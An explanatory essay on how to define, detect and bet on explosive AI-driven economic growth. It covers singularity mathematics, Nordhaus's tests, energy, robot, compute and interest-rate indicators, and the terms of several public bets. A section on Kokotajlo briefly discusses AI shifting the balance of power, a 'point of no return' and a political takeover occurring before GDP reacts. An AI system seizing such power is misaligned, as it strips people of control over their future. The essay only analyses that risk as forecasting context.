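Very similar functions can differ in whether they produce a singularity. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) still gives no singularity, but raising ln(ln A) to any power above 1 produces one. Ord's table of growth rates includes many functions of each kind. He considers A ln A plausible when the two factors have different causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom is more productive by a factor of ln A because they learn from one another.

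Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as exp(0.05t²), which is finite on every date, though many readers of the economics literature would take the pattern as a sign of a hyperbola. More generally, whether the integral is finite depends on f at every level up to infinity, so no finite stretch of data can settle it. Ord considers returns above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for a singularity.

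### The time one feedback loop takes

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back at once. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of the gain.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gain instead arrives only once a year, so that each year's A is last year's A plus its square, A is 2 after one year, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows very fast but is still finite after any finite number of years. With a fixed generation time there is therefore no singularity, however large each step becomes.

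A singularity therefore requires the loops to get shorter, fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double the speed of those computers. At twice the speed, the next doubling takes them one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings is complete after four years. The size of each gain hardly matters, because adding the same small amount each time is enough if the loops shrink fast enough.

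Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a month, the loop would speed up for just under four years and then settle into monthly doublings. This is the second shape in the table, in which growth accelerates to a new steady rate. Ord expects AI progress to follow something like this path, then slow as capability nears a ceiling. Once he accounts for the time each loop takes, superexponential growth without a singularity becomes the ordinary case rather than a mathematical curiosity.

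This argument is strong against literal singularities but weak against very fast growth. Ord himself notes that AI research running at ten times human speed would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### From AI capability to world output

Ord writes about AI capability, but the integral test and the argument about loops are mathematical and apply to any quantity that contributes to its own growth, including output. The minimum length of a loop probably limits output more than it limits AI capability, because the loops that raise output run through mines, factories and power plants. Ord's examples of loops in AI research range from seconds, for software that manages a model's work, to decades, for a new way of printing chips. In the earlier example, where each machine takes a year to copy itself, the machine sector can at most double each year.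 Growth in output is therefore more likely to settle at some high rate than to keep accelerating.

Measurement is also a problem for intelligence, which has no natural scale. The same progress can be exponential on one measure and linear on its logarithm, so whether growth is superexponential depends on the measure chosen. The choice usually doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. It can matter, though, when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, if a system's average time between failures becomes infinite, its success rate only reaches 100 percent.

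Percentage changes in real output are meaningful, but the shape of its growth curve can depend on the price index. In Trammell's extreme model, the quantity of each good in turn reaches a singularity, where it becomes infinite, while chain-weighted GDP grows at a constant exponential rate.

A singularity in intelligence also need not produce one in output. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and assume AI improves itself without limit at the cognitive ones. If production requires the physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output then explodes only if the AI also finds ways to raise productivity in physical tasks without limit.

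### Nordhaus's tests

If a singularity were coming, ordinary economic statistics might give some warning. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he drafted in 2015 and published in 2021. The revised draft, Nordhaus (2017), defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, information capital, such as computers and software, keeps improving and can easily replace labour. When capital earns nearly all income, the growth rate grows exponentially, so this is a Type I explosion, not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

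He simulated an economy with a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when capital gets cheaper. When it is above 1, they switch enough that capital's share of income rises. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent when capital's share of income passed 80 percent.

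Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The table gives his results and shows what happened to each test in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates the exercise every month.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate |
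| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Neutral evidence |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising faster than output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | Positive, more than 100 years away | Two indicators mild, one strong |
| Productivity gains that the official figures miss | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

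Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s, and the elasticity was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below 1. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, a pace that would take it to 80 percent around 2100.

Nordhaus's dates deserve less weight than his negative results, because he extended past trends, which would not hold if growth accelerated. In the worked hyperbola, growth rises from 3.0 to 3.5 percent in the first ten years. A straight line through those two figures reaches 30 percent after about 500 years, while the hyperbola reaches it after about 60. Nordhaus called his projections primitive. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated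 model of technological change.

Stanford's researchers kept three of the six tests and added others, including interest rates and energy use, making 12 indicators in total. In the July 2026 update, six were neutral, four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed strong evidence. The lab found no decisive evidence overall. The neutral indicators included output growth and both measures of productivity growth, where an explosion would eventually have to appear.

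The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than the label suggests. The lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level, and calls a reading strong if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the values expected under that flat trend. A series that has been rising slowly for decades can pass by continuing to rise, and the lab's notes describe both indicators as continuing their historical upward trend.

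Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise before a singularity. The lab argues that the ratio could rise early on but would probably fall once machines drove growth, because each unit of capital would produce more. Since the ratio could move either way, a test for an approaching singularity can't treat a change in it as a warning.

More recent productivity data are consistent with the lab's neutral verdict. American labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent over the same period, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

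### How models of automated research define an explosion

Several economists have recently modelled what happens when AI does AI research, and for most of them an explosion is a property of an equation. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek named their 2026 paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Ord describes the approach, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and the amount of AI labour is A times the computing power available. Putting that labour into the standard equation for research gives

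dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ again accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. The condition does not include a percentage. Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion in the efficiency, and therefore the quantity, of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each system. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that the four economists treat AI as one sector in a feedback loop that covers the whole economy, so their work is closer than most to a claim about output.

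Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives the most exact definition of an explosion. He holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, and defines an explosion by how the growth rate g of AI technology changes as its level, A, rises. Eventually, each 1% increase in A must raise g by at least some fixed positive percentage. Formally, d ln g / d ln A must stay above some positive number as A becomes large. He notes that in his model this is equivalent to A becoming infinite in finite time.

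The equivalence holds because Tadepalli uses power laws. In Ord's case, dA/dt = A ln A, so the growth rate is ln A, and d ln g / d ln A is 1/ln A, which shrinks towards zero as A grows. Growth would accelerate forever without meeting Tadepalli's definition. Applied to output, the definition would also exclude the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues.

In his model, progress accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in two ways, by doing more of the research tasks and by doing them with less computing. He expresses each as a rate of return, which must be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time.

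The 49 percent figure is the chance of an explosion in AI technology, not in economic growth, and an explosion in his sense can be mild. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by about 1.05, so a tenfold rise in the growth rate would take about 47 doublings. The model would still have a singularity, but the model's limits would probably take effect long before anyone noticed an explosion.

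Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model, which has much in common with Tadepalli's, is about automation across the economy. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that automating intelligence could make American growth accelerate, but that "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. Desktop computer users have 100 million times as many transistors as they could have had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Jones sets no threshold for acceleration, so a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent over several decades would confirm his claim but fall far short of explosive growth in Davidson's sense.

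### What a 30 percent threshold can detect

All four shapes can pass a 30 percent threshold, and so can a large enough level effect. The table shows four economies from the moment each reaches 30 percent growth. One keeps growing at that rate. In the other three, the growth rate is rising at that moment by 15 percent of its value per year. Of these three, one approaches a ceiling of 60 percent, one is a double exponential, and one is the hyperbola with e = 0.5.

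| Shape | Growth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time for first doubling | Time for third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exponential | 30 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Rising to a steady 60 percent | 34 percent | 43 percent | 49 percent | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Double exponential | 35 percent | 47 percent | 64 percent | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
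| Hyperbola | 35 percent | 55 percent | 120 percent | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |

After a year, the three accelerating economies differ by less than one percentage point, and their first doubling times are within a month of each other. Ordinary revisions to GDP could hide a difference that small. The hyperbola stands out after about four years, less than three years before its singularity. Even then, the data would only show that a hyperbola had fitted so far, because the loops might be about to reach their shortest possible length.

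A 30 percent threshold also misses some growth that theorists call explosive. If growth started at 3 percent and the rate rose by 1 percent of itself each year, it would reach about 8 percent after a century and 30 percent after 230 years. This is a Type I explosion, but a forecast ending in 2100 would not show growth reaching the threshold. The threshold would also exclude any acceleration that levels off below 30 percent, though a permanent rise to 20 percent would change the world far more this century than that slow explosion.

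The threshold is enough to test a claim about how fast the economy will grow, whatever the shape of the curve. A claim that growth will keep accelerating needs a separate test, such as requiring each of the next three doublings of output to take less time than the one before. All three accelerating economies in the table would pass this test within about five years. It would rule out steady exponential growth, but it could not distinguish hyperbolic growth from growth that was about to level off.

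## Using physical, computing and market indicators

World output figures are published late and often revised, and chain-weighting can make an enormous rise in production look small. Some people therefore prefer to track physical quantities, such as kilowatt-hours, robots and chips, or daily market prices. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the possibility that GDP might also miss the arrival of very capable AI if governments kept it out of industries such as housing and medicine. At least one bet on explosive growth includes a clause about energy use.

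These indicators are not always published sooner than GDP estimates. The main robot figures for 2025 came out in late September 2026, five months after the IMF's April estimate of world output for the same year.

### Whether the decisive events come before growth

Kokotajlo raises a more radical objection to GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a December 2020 post. He thinks AI forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but each would require its own set of AI abilities and follow after its own delay. He sees no reason to expect them at the same time unless someone shows that the abilities and delays nearly match.

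AI could shift the balance of power before it speeds up economic growth, and cost is one reason. AI speeds up the whole economy only when it is cheaper than people in a large share of jobs, and firms then need years to design products and build factories. A system that cost $1 million a day to run would not speed up the economy, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo also imagines a cold war in which governments keep the best AI to themselves, so that growth stays normal while the balance of power changes. He accepts that growth could come first, and claims only that GDP is loosely connected to what matters.

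Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output only picked up strongly around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* cited estimates that world population growth was 0.18 percent a year for 1700 and 0.41 percent for 1820, and concluded that growth was already taking off by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first, but thought most of his points applied to it too.

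One reply is that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before a catastrophe is possible. Kokotajlo answers that AI might have to automate something like 30 percent of human tasks to speed up growth, and that this could also be enough for a catastrophe. In the GATE model described earlier, however, growth passes 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. If both are right, faster GDP growth and the risk of catastrophe would arrive at about the same time, apart from the delays.

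The argument is a good reason not to use GDP as an alarm for AI risk, but it doesn't affect whether a particular year of growth was explosive. Most physical indicators share GDP's weakness as an alarm, because a political takeover would not need more steel or electricity.

### Energy, electricity and steel

World energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the total as 655 exajoules. World output grew by about 3.5 percent at purchasing power parity, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 2 percent. If that ratio kept falling at the same pace, 30 percent growth in output would need about 27 percent growth in energy use.

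A threshold of 10 percent would give an earlier signal, and normal year-to-year variation would still be unlikely to reach it. Reaching it would require adding about 65 exajoules in a year, nearly eight times the increase in 2025. Smaller changes can have ordinary causes. For example, the IEA attributes part of the slowdown in 2025 to lower demand for cooling.

Energy use could miss explosive growth if efficiency improved quickly enough. For output to grow by 30 percent a year while energy use stayed flat, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 23 percent a year, about eleven times the current pace. After a decade, each unit of output would need one-fourteenth of the energy it needs now. Such rapid gains are hard to imagine if growth comes from robots building factories, but easier to imagine for a few years if it comes from software, research and other services.

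The way statisticians count primary energy, meaning energy before its conversion into electricity or other forms, makes them more likely to miss a boom. For a coal plant, they count the energy in the coal it burns, which is about two and a half times the electricity it produces, but for solar panels they count only the electricity. If a country replaced 100 units of coal power with solar power, its primary energy use would fall from about 250 units to 100, even though its factories had just as much electricity. Solar power was the largest source of growth in world energy supply in 2025 and met more than a quarter of the increase in demand.

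Electricity avoids most of that problem. World demand grew by 3 percent in 2025 to 28,600 terawatt-hours, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. Even at the 2027 rate, demand would take almost 19 years to double. Reaching a 10 percent growth threshold would require an extra 2,900 terawatt-hours in a year, more than three times the 2025 increase.

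Data centres could not easily cause a false alarm at that level. Their demand rose by 17 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), but industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more to total growth. If data centres used 2 percent of the world's electricity, their consumption would have to grow sixfold in a year to add 10 points to total growth. Electrification is a more likely source of error. When drivers replace petrol cars with electric ones, electricity demand rises even if they drive no further. Demand from electric vehicles grew by 38 percent in 2025.

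Steel production is the usual indicator for heavy industry. The World Steel Association counted a little under 1.9 billion tonnes of crude steel worldwide in 2024, slightly less than in 2021, although world economic output grew every year in between. Steel use follows construction, so a property slump in China can pull steel production down while the rest of the economy grows.

Steel output would rise with a boom in power plants and factories but hardly at all with a boom in robots. A hundred million new robots weighing a tonne each would be twenty times the number now working in factories, but they would use only about 5 percent of a year's steel. If steel output grew by 10 percent or more a year for several years, that would be good evidence that the world was building unusually fast. Flat output would be only weak evidence that the world economy was not growing quickly.

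### Robots and how fast they could copy themselves

The number of industrial robots rose by 9 percent in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate the stock would double in about eight years. The federation also reports that the stock has more than doubled in the past seven years, which implies average growth of more than 10 percent a year, slightly faster than in 2025.

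Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000 because nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. For the number in use to grow by 30 percent in a year, factories would have to install about 1.7 million. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robots went out of use before then, the number in use would grow by only about 12 percent a year.

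The count doesn't measure how capable each robot is, and it covers industrial robots, not humanoids. Humanoid sales could grow very quickly without much effect on the economy. About 7,000 went to industrial and professional users in 2025, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, and Bank of America expects deliveries of about 90,000 in 2026. If the two figures are comparable, that is a thirteenfold rise in a year. Some of the robots sold in 2025 were meant to collect training data for AI models, and carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

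The time that robots and their factories would need to make a full copy of themselves without human labour is a more useful indicator of explosive growth than the growth of the robot stock. Suppose a group of factories and robots is worth $3 billion and can produce $1 billion of the same kinds of equipment a year. If it reinvests everything and nothing wears out, it grows by a third each year and doubles in 2.4 years. The group has to include everything it depends on, such as mines, power plants and chip factories, because robots that could assemble other robots in a week would still have to wait for parts and electricity.

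The most direct attempt to estimate this time is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and the robots and factories copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third, extremely small machines build things on a molecular scale and might eventually replicate in days or weeks. The estimate of days or weeks is much more speculative than the one-year figure because it extrapolates from how costs fall with experience and how fast living things reproduce.

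A robot count would miss the first stage, because the extra output comes from people working under better direction. If the tenfold rise took five years, physical output would grow by 58 percent a year without any increase in the number of robots.

In the second stage, by contrast, robots could provide several years' warning. In the earlier example, the machine sector doubled every year. If it started at 0.1 percent of total output instead of 5 percent, growth would pass 30 percent in year 10 instead of year 5. Seeing the sector double in each of the first three years would be strong evidence that machines could copy themselves quickly. It would be much weaker evidence that they could keep doing so until they dominated the economy, because they might run short of copper, land or buyers long before then.

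A reasonable threshold is a copying time below 2.6 years, the doubling time at 30 percent growth. Nobody publishes copying times, because no factory complex yet builds all of its own equipment without people. Forecasters would have to estimate them from engineering data, and a company demonstrating its robots would have an incentive to leave out the parts it buys from others.

### Computing power and false alarms

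The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of the year, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022.

A threshold of 30 percent growth in computing power would have given a false alarm every year since 2022. Computing power can grow this quickly because it started from a tiny base and chips keep improving. The companies that run the largest data centres have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so these companies can more than double the computing power they buy each year (1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2).

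The growth rate of computing power depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. In November it reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than raw speed, had grown 4.6-fold. Quarterly figures are more erratic. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be sixteenfold growth if it continued for a year.

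None of these figures measures the computing that people use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the peak speeds in the chips' specifications and counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. It counts 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were in use if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error that large would be far too large for GDP, but computing power grows by a factor of 1.5 in about five months.

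In the same industry, electricity use can also understate growth in physical capacity. In 2025 the stock of AI computing power tripled, while data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent. The two figures don't cover quite the same equipment, since many data centres do other work and some new chips were not yet running. Growth in computing power also need not bring similar growth in world output. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI production was still under 1 percent of American GDP.

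Spending on computing could be a more useful signal than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1 percent of world output. It calculates that growing computing power fourfold every year would eventually require spending to more than double each year, even as chips improve. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032. If world output grew by 3 percent a year, that would be about 6 percent of output in 2030 and more than a fifth in 2032, close to the share of output that the world now invests in total.

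Fourfold growth in computing could not continue into the 2030s on those terms unless the economy was also growing much faster. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion and expects frontier developers either to slow down or to dominate the industry first. A sensible threshold might therefore be AI investment above 5 percent of world output for several years. Spending at that level would show that investors were committing resources on the scale that explosive growth needs, but it could also be a bubble, since companies can spend that much on data centres whose services turn out to be in little demand.

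### What interest rates can reveal

If everyone expected to be fourteen times richer in ten years, many people would want to borrow against their future income and few would want to lend, so interest rates would rise until borrowing matched lending. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, to argue that bond investors were not expecting transformative AI in the next few decades. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

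They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In their baseline, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, so expected growth of 30 percent gives a real interest rate of about 31 percent. The rate would be 61 percent with γ at 2 and 16 percent with γ at 0.5. All of these rates are far above what lenders in rich countries now charge governments.

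Long-term bond yields would rise long before the growth began. Suppose investors were certain that consumption would grow by 3 percent a year for twenty years and then by 30 percent a year for ten. A thirty-year bond would already have to yield about 12 percent.

Ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded around 2 percent during 2025, according to the US Treasury. Investors as a group clearly don't regard years of 30 percent growth as close to certain, but the yield is much less clear evidence about smaller probabilities. The next table assumes that growth over the next ten years will average either 30 percent or 3 percent, and uses the baseline values of ρ and γ.

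| Chance of 30 percent growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 23.0 percent |
| Certain | 31.3 percent |

The yield on a bond rises slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely, because the bond pays the same amount either way but people value that payment much more if growth stays slow and they are poorer. A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth would therefore add only about one percentage point to the yield. Real interest rates move that much for ordinary reasons, such as central bank policy or government borrowing.

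The equation also predicts too high a real rate when investors expect normal growth. With 2 percent growth in consumption per person, it predicts a real rate of 3 percent, not 2. Taken literally, today's yield would imply that investors expect slower growth than normal. Changes in yields are therefore more informative than their level.

The equation depends on how fast savers expect their own consumption to grow, not on how fast output grows. If a few owners received most of the gains, other savers might expect to lose their jobs and save more, which would push rates down. In the earlier example of a machine sector, output grew by 44.5 percent in year 5 and human consumption by 3 percent, which would imply a real rate of only about 4 percent. Rates would rise much further if savers could buy the machines, since nobody would lend at 4 percent when a machine could copy itself in a year. New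 goods also weaken the link, because someone who expected AI to produce a cure for ageing might want more money later, no matter how rich they became.

Another objection is that the people who set bond prices may not have thought much about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who disagrees with the market could bet that rates will rise, and would profit once other investors changed their minds, even before explosive growth began. That is true, but other investors can take years to change their minds, and few people can afford to hold a losing position for that long, so prices could stay wrong even if some investors were right.

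Real interest rates would rise if investors expected rapid growth, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that they would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because people would then have little reason to save. A rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates, in many countries at once and without a change in central bank policy, would be a striking signal, but it could reflect either expectation.

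Kokotajlo prefers the market value of the leading AI projects to GDP as an indicator. Market value responds quickly, but it can rise for years without any visible effect on world output. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and even the higher figure is about 0.02 percent of world output. Share prices are also harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth would raise both future profits and interest rates, and higher rates would make those profits worth less today, so share prices could move either way.

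### What each indicator can settle

The readings to look for below are judgements, chosen to be far enough above recent growth that ordinary fluctuations would rarely reach them.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Reading to look for | What it would confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | Up 1.3 percent in 2025 | Growth of 10 percent a year | Physical activity is expanding several times faster than usual | How much output rose, since efficiency changes too |
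| Electricity demand | Up 3 percent in 2025 | Growth of 10 percent a year | Industry or machines are using far more power | How much of the rise replaces other fuels |
| Steel output | Slightly lower in 2024 than in 2021 | Growth of 10 percent for several years | A worldwide construction boom | Growth in services, software and small machines |
| Industrial robots | Up 9 percent in 2025 | Growth of 30 percent a year | Factories are automating much faster | Whether total output is rising as fast |
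| Copying time of robots and factories | No complete example | Less than 2.6 years | A machine sector could grow explosively by itself | Whether it will become large enough to matter |
| AI computing power | Tripled in 2025 | AI investment above 5 percent of world output | Investors are committing resources on an economy-wide scale | Whether buyers want the resulting services |
| Long-term real interest rates | About 2 percent in the United States in 2025 | A rise of several points in many countries | Investors expect something drastic | Whether they expect growth or catastrophe, and whether they are right |
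| Market value of AI firms | Revenue at one leading firm tripled in a quarter | No reliable threshold | Investors expect large profits from AI | Whether those profits come with faster world growth |

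## Writing a rule that can be settled

An electricity figure or a bond yield can support a claim about explosive growth, but it can settle a bet only if the parties agreed beforehand which values would count. A resolution rule is a written statement of the conditions, data source and date used to decide whether a forecast came true or who won a bet. Several people have bet money on very fast growth, and their rules are useful models because each party had a reason to look for loopholes.

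### The August 2026 bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on the social network X, and within two days five people had agreed on terms. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person has risen by at least 15 percent within a single year. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, and at those 4 to 1 odds it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. There are three separate bets. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Ho staked $100,000 against Albanie's $25,000 and another $100,000 against Cohen's $25,000.

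The threshold is half the usual one for explosive growth and applies to one country, but the short deadline makes the bet demanding.

The parties use a single published series, BEA's seasonally adjusted quarterly real GDP per person. This choice settles many of the questions in earlier sections. Output is gross and chain-weighted, and free chatbots count only as far as BEA counts them. The parties also accept any changes BEA makes to its methods before 2034, such as a new price index for software.

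The fast-growth side wins if output per person in some quarter is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least four quarters earlier. Without the four-quarter gap, even explosive growth of 30 percent a year would fail the test, because each quarter would be only 6.8 percent above the last. Comparing output with its earlier peak also excludes rebounds, as does the prior-peak rule that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

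One quarter is enough to win. That would be reckless in Ireland, where GDP has moved by 10 percent in a quarter, but it is safer in an economy as large as the American one. It also gives a quick result. If output per person began growing at a 30 percent annual rate in January 2030, it would be about 19 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and BEA would publish that figure around the end of October.

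Moll posted the peak clause so that he can't lose just because of a recovery. MacAskill posted a clause that limits the population to human beings so that he can't lose just because statisticians have started counting AI systems as people.

BEA revises its figures, so the rule has to specify which release counts. The bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. But if a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter, which comes out about two months after the first. Moll and Ho win if no quarter has qualified when BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, in early 2034, unless that estimate is also between 14.5 and 15.5 percent.

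These terms slightly favour the fast-growth side. If BEA first put growth at 13 percent for some quarter in 2030 and raised it to 16 percent two years later, MacAskill would win the bet on the later release. If BEA started at 16 percent and then cut the figure to 13, he would keep his winnings. Three-point revisions would be extraordinary today, but they might not be in an economy with a large AI sector whose prices were collapsing.

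A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, such as one over what to do if BEA abandons the series, but the parties have put off choosing the arbiter. This is the weakest clause, because they would have to agree on a person while already in a dispute about the bet.

The rule doesn't mention AI, although the title does. The US economy grew by 18.9 percent in 1942, and the fast-growth side could win the bet through another wartime mobilisation on that scale, without AI. Requiring AI to be the cause would prevent this, but the parties would then need a way to prove what caused the growth, and economists still argue about the causes of booms that ended decades ago.

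Moll explains why he took the bet in an essay with Alex Imas. They argue that explosive growth soon would require several things to go right together. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what it automates. Somebody would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research enormously without enabling cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely for 10 to 15 years, so growth of 12 percent a year from 2030 would prove the essay wrong, but Moll would still win the bet.

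The bet may have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a 9 November post by the economist Arnold Kling, gives the same threshold, deadline and odds, but has Moll risking $80,000 to win $20,000. It also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, neither of whom appears in the August terms. The new stakes are exactly double Moll's original ones, which would fit a second bettor matching MacAskill, but the report is second-hand. If it is right about Hanson, he is betting against 15 percent growth by 2033, although his 2001 model had output growing at something like 40 percent a year. The two positions are compatible because the model described what cheap machine workers would do and left their arrival date open.

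### Barnett's bets

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to bring explosive growth, made two similar bets in 2023, both at 4 to 1. The wording is on Bet On It, the blog of the economist Bryan Caplan. In the first bet, Ted Sanders pays if, by 1 January 2043, either real GWP or world primary energy consumption in any year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. In the second, Caplan pays only if GWP meets that condition.

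The energy condition gives Barnett a second way to win if GDP does not reflect a boom in physical production. It is hard to meet because energy use would have to rise by about 197 exajoules in a year, more than twenty times the increase in 2025.

Caplan's version is short enough to remember, but it names no data source or arbiter, so he and Barnett could end up like Anna and Ben in the first section, who disagreed only because they weighted countries differently. The wording also doesn't make clear whether 2042 is included. By the deadline of 1 January 2043, that year's output will be complete, but nobody will have published a full count of it.

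Even people who agree to a rule can lose track of its threshold. Caplan defends his side by asking how world output could more than double in a year when builders wait a decade for permits, but he loses if growth reaches 30 percent. His permit argument also applies to 30 percent growth, but with less force.

Sanders and Barnett's contract has a smaller mistake. It sets the stakes by the closing price of a share fund on 1 July 2023, a Saturday, when the market was closed. The parties can easily use Friday's price, but a similar mistake in the growth condition could be expensive.

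A prediction market on the same event, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, does name its sources, which are the World Bank, the IMF and the United Nations, "or an alternative highly credible institution". A figure from any one of them is enough. This makes a deadlock unlikely but favours the yes side, because growth only has to pass the threshold on the most generous set of weights. In Anna and Ben's economy, an IMF figure at PPP would settle the question as yes even though the World Bank's headline figure was below 30 percent.

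### Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events for a score instead of money. Its question *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) uses the same peak rule as Barnett's bets but has no fixed deadline. In November 2025 the estimate from 114 forecasters was January 2055. A related question about energy consumption had an estimate of August 2073, so forecasters don't expect the energy condition to be met first.

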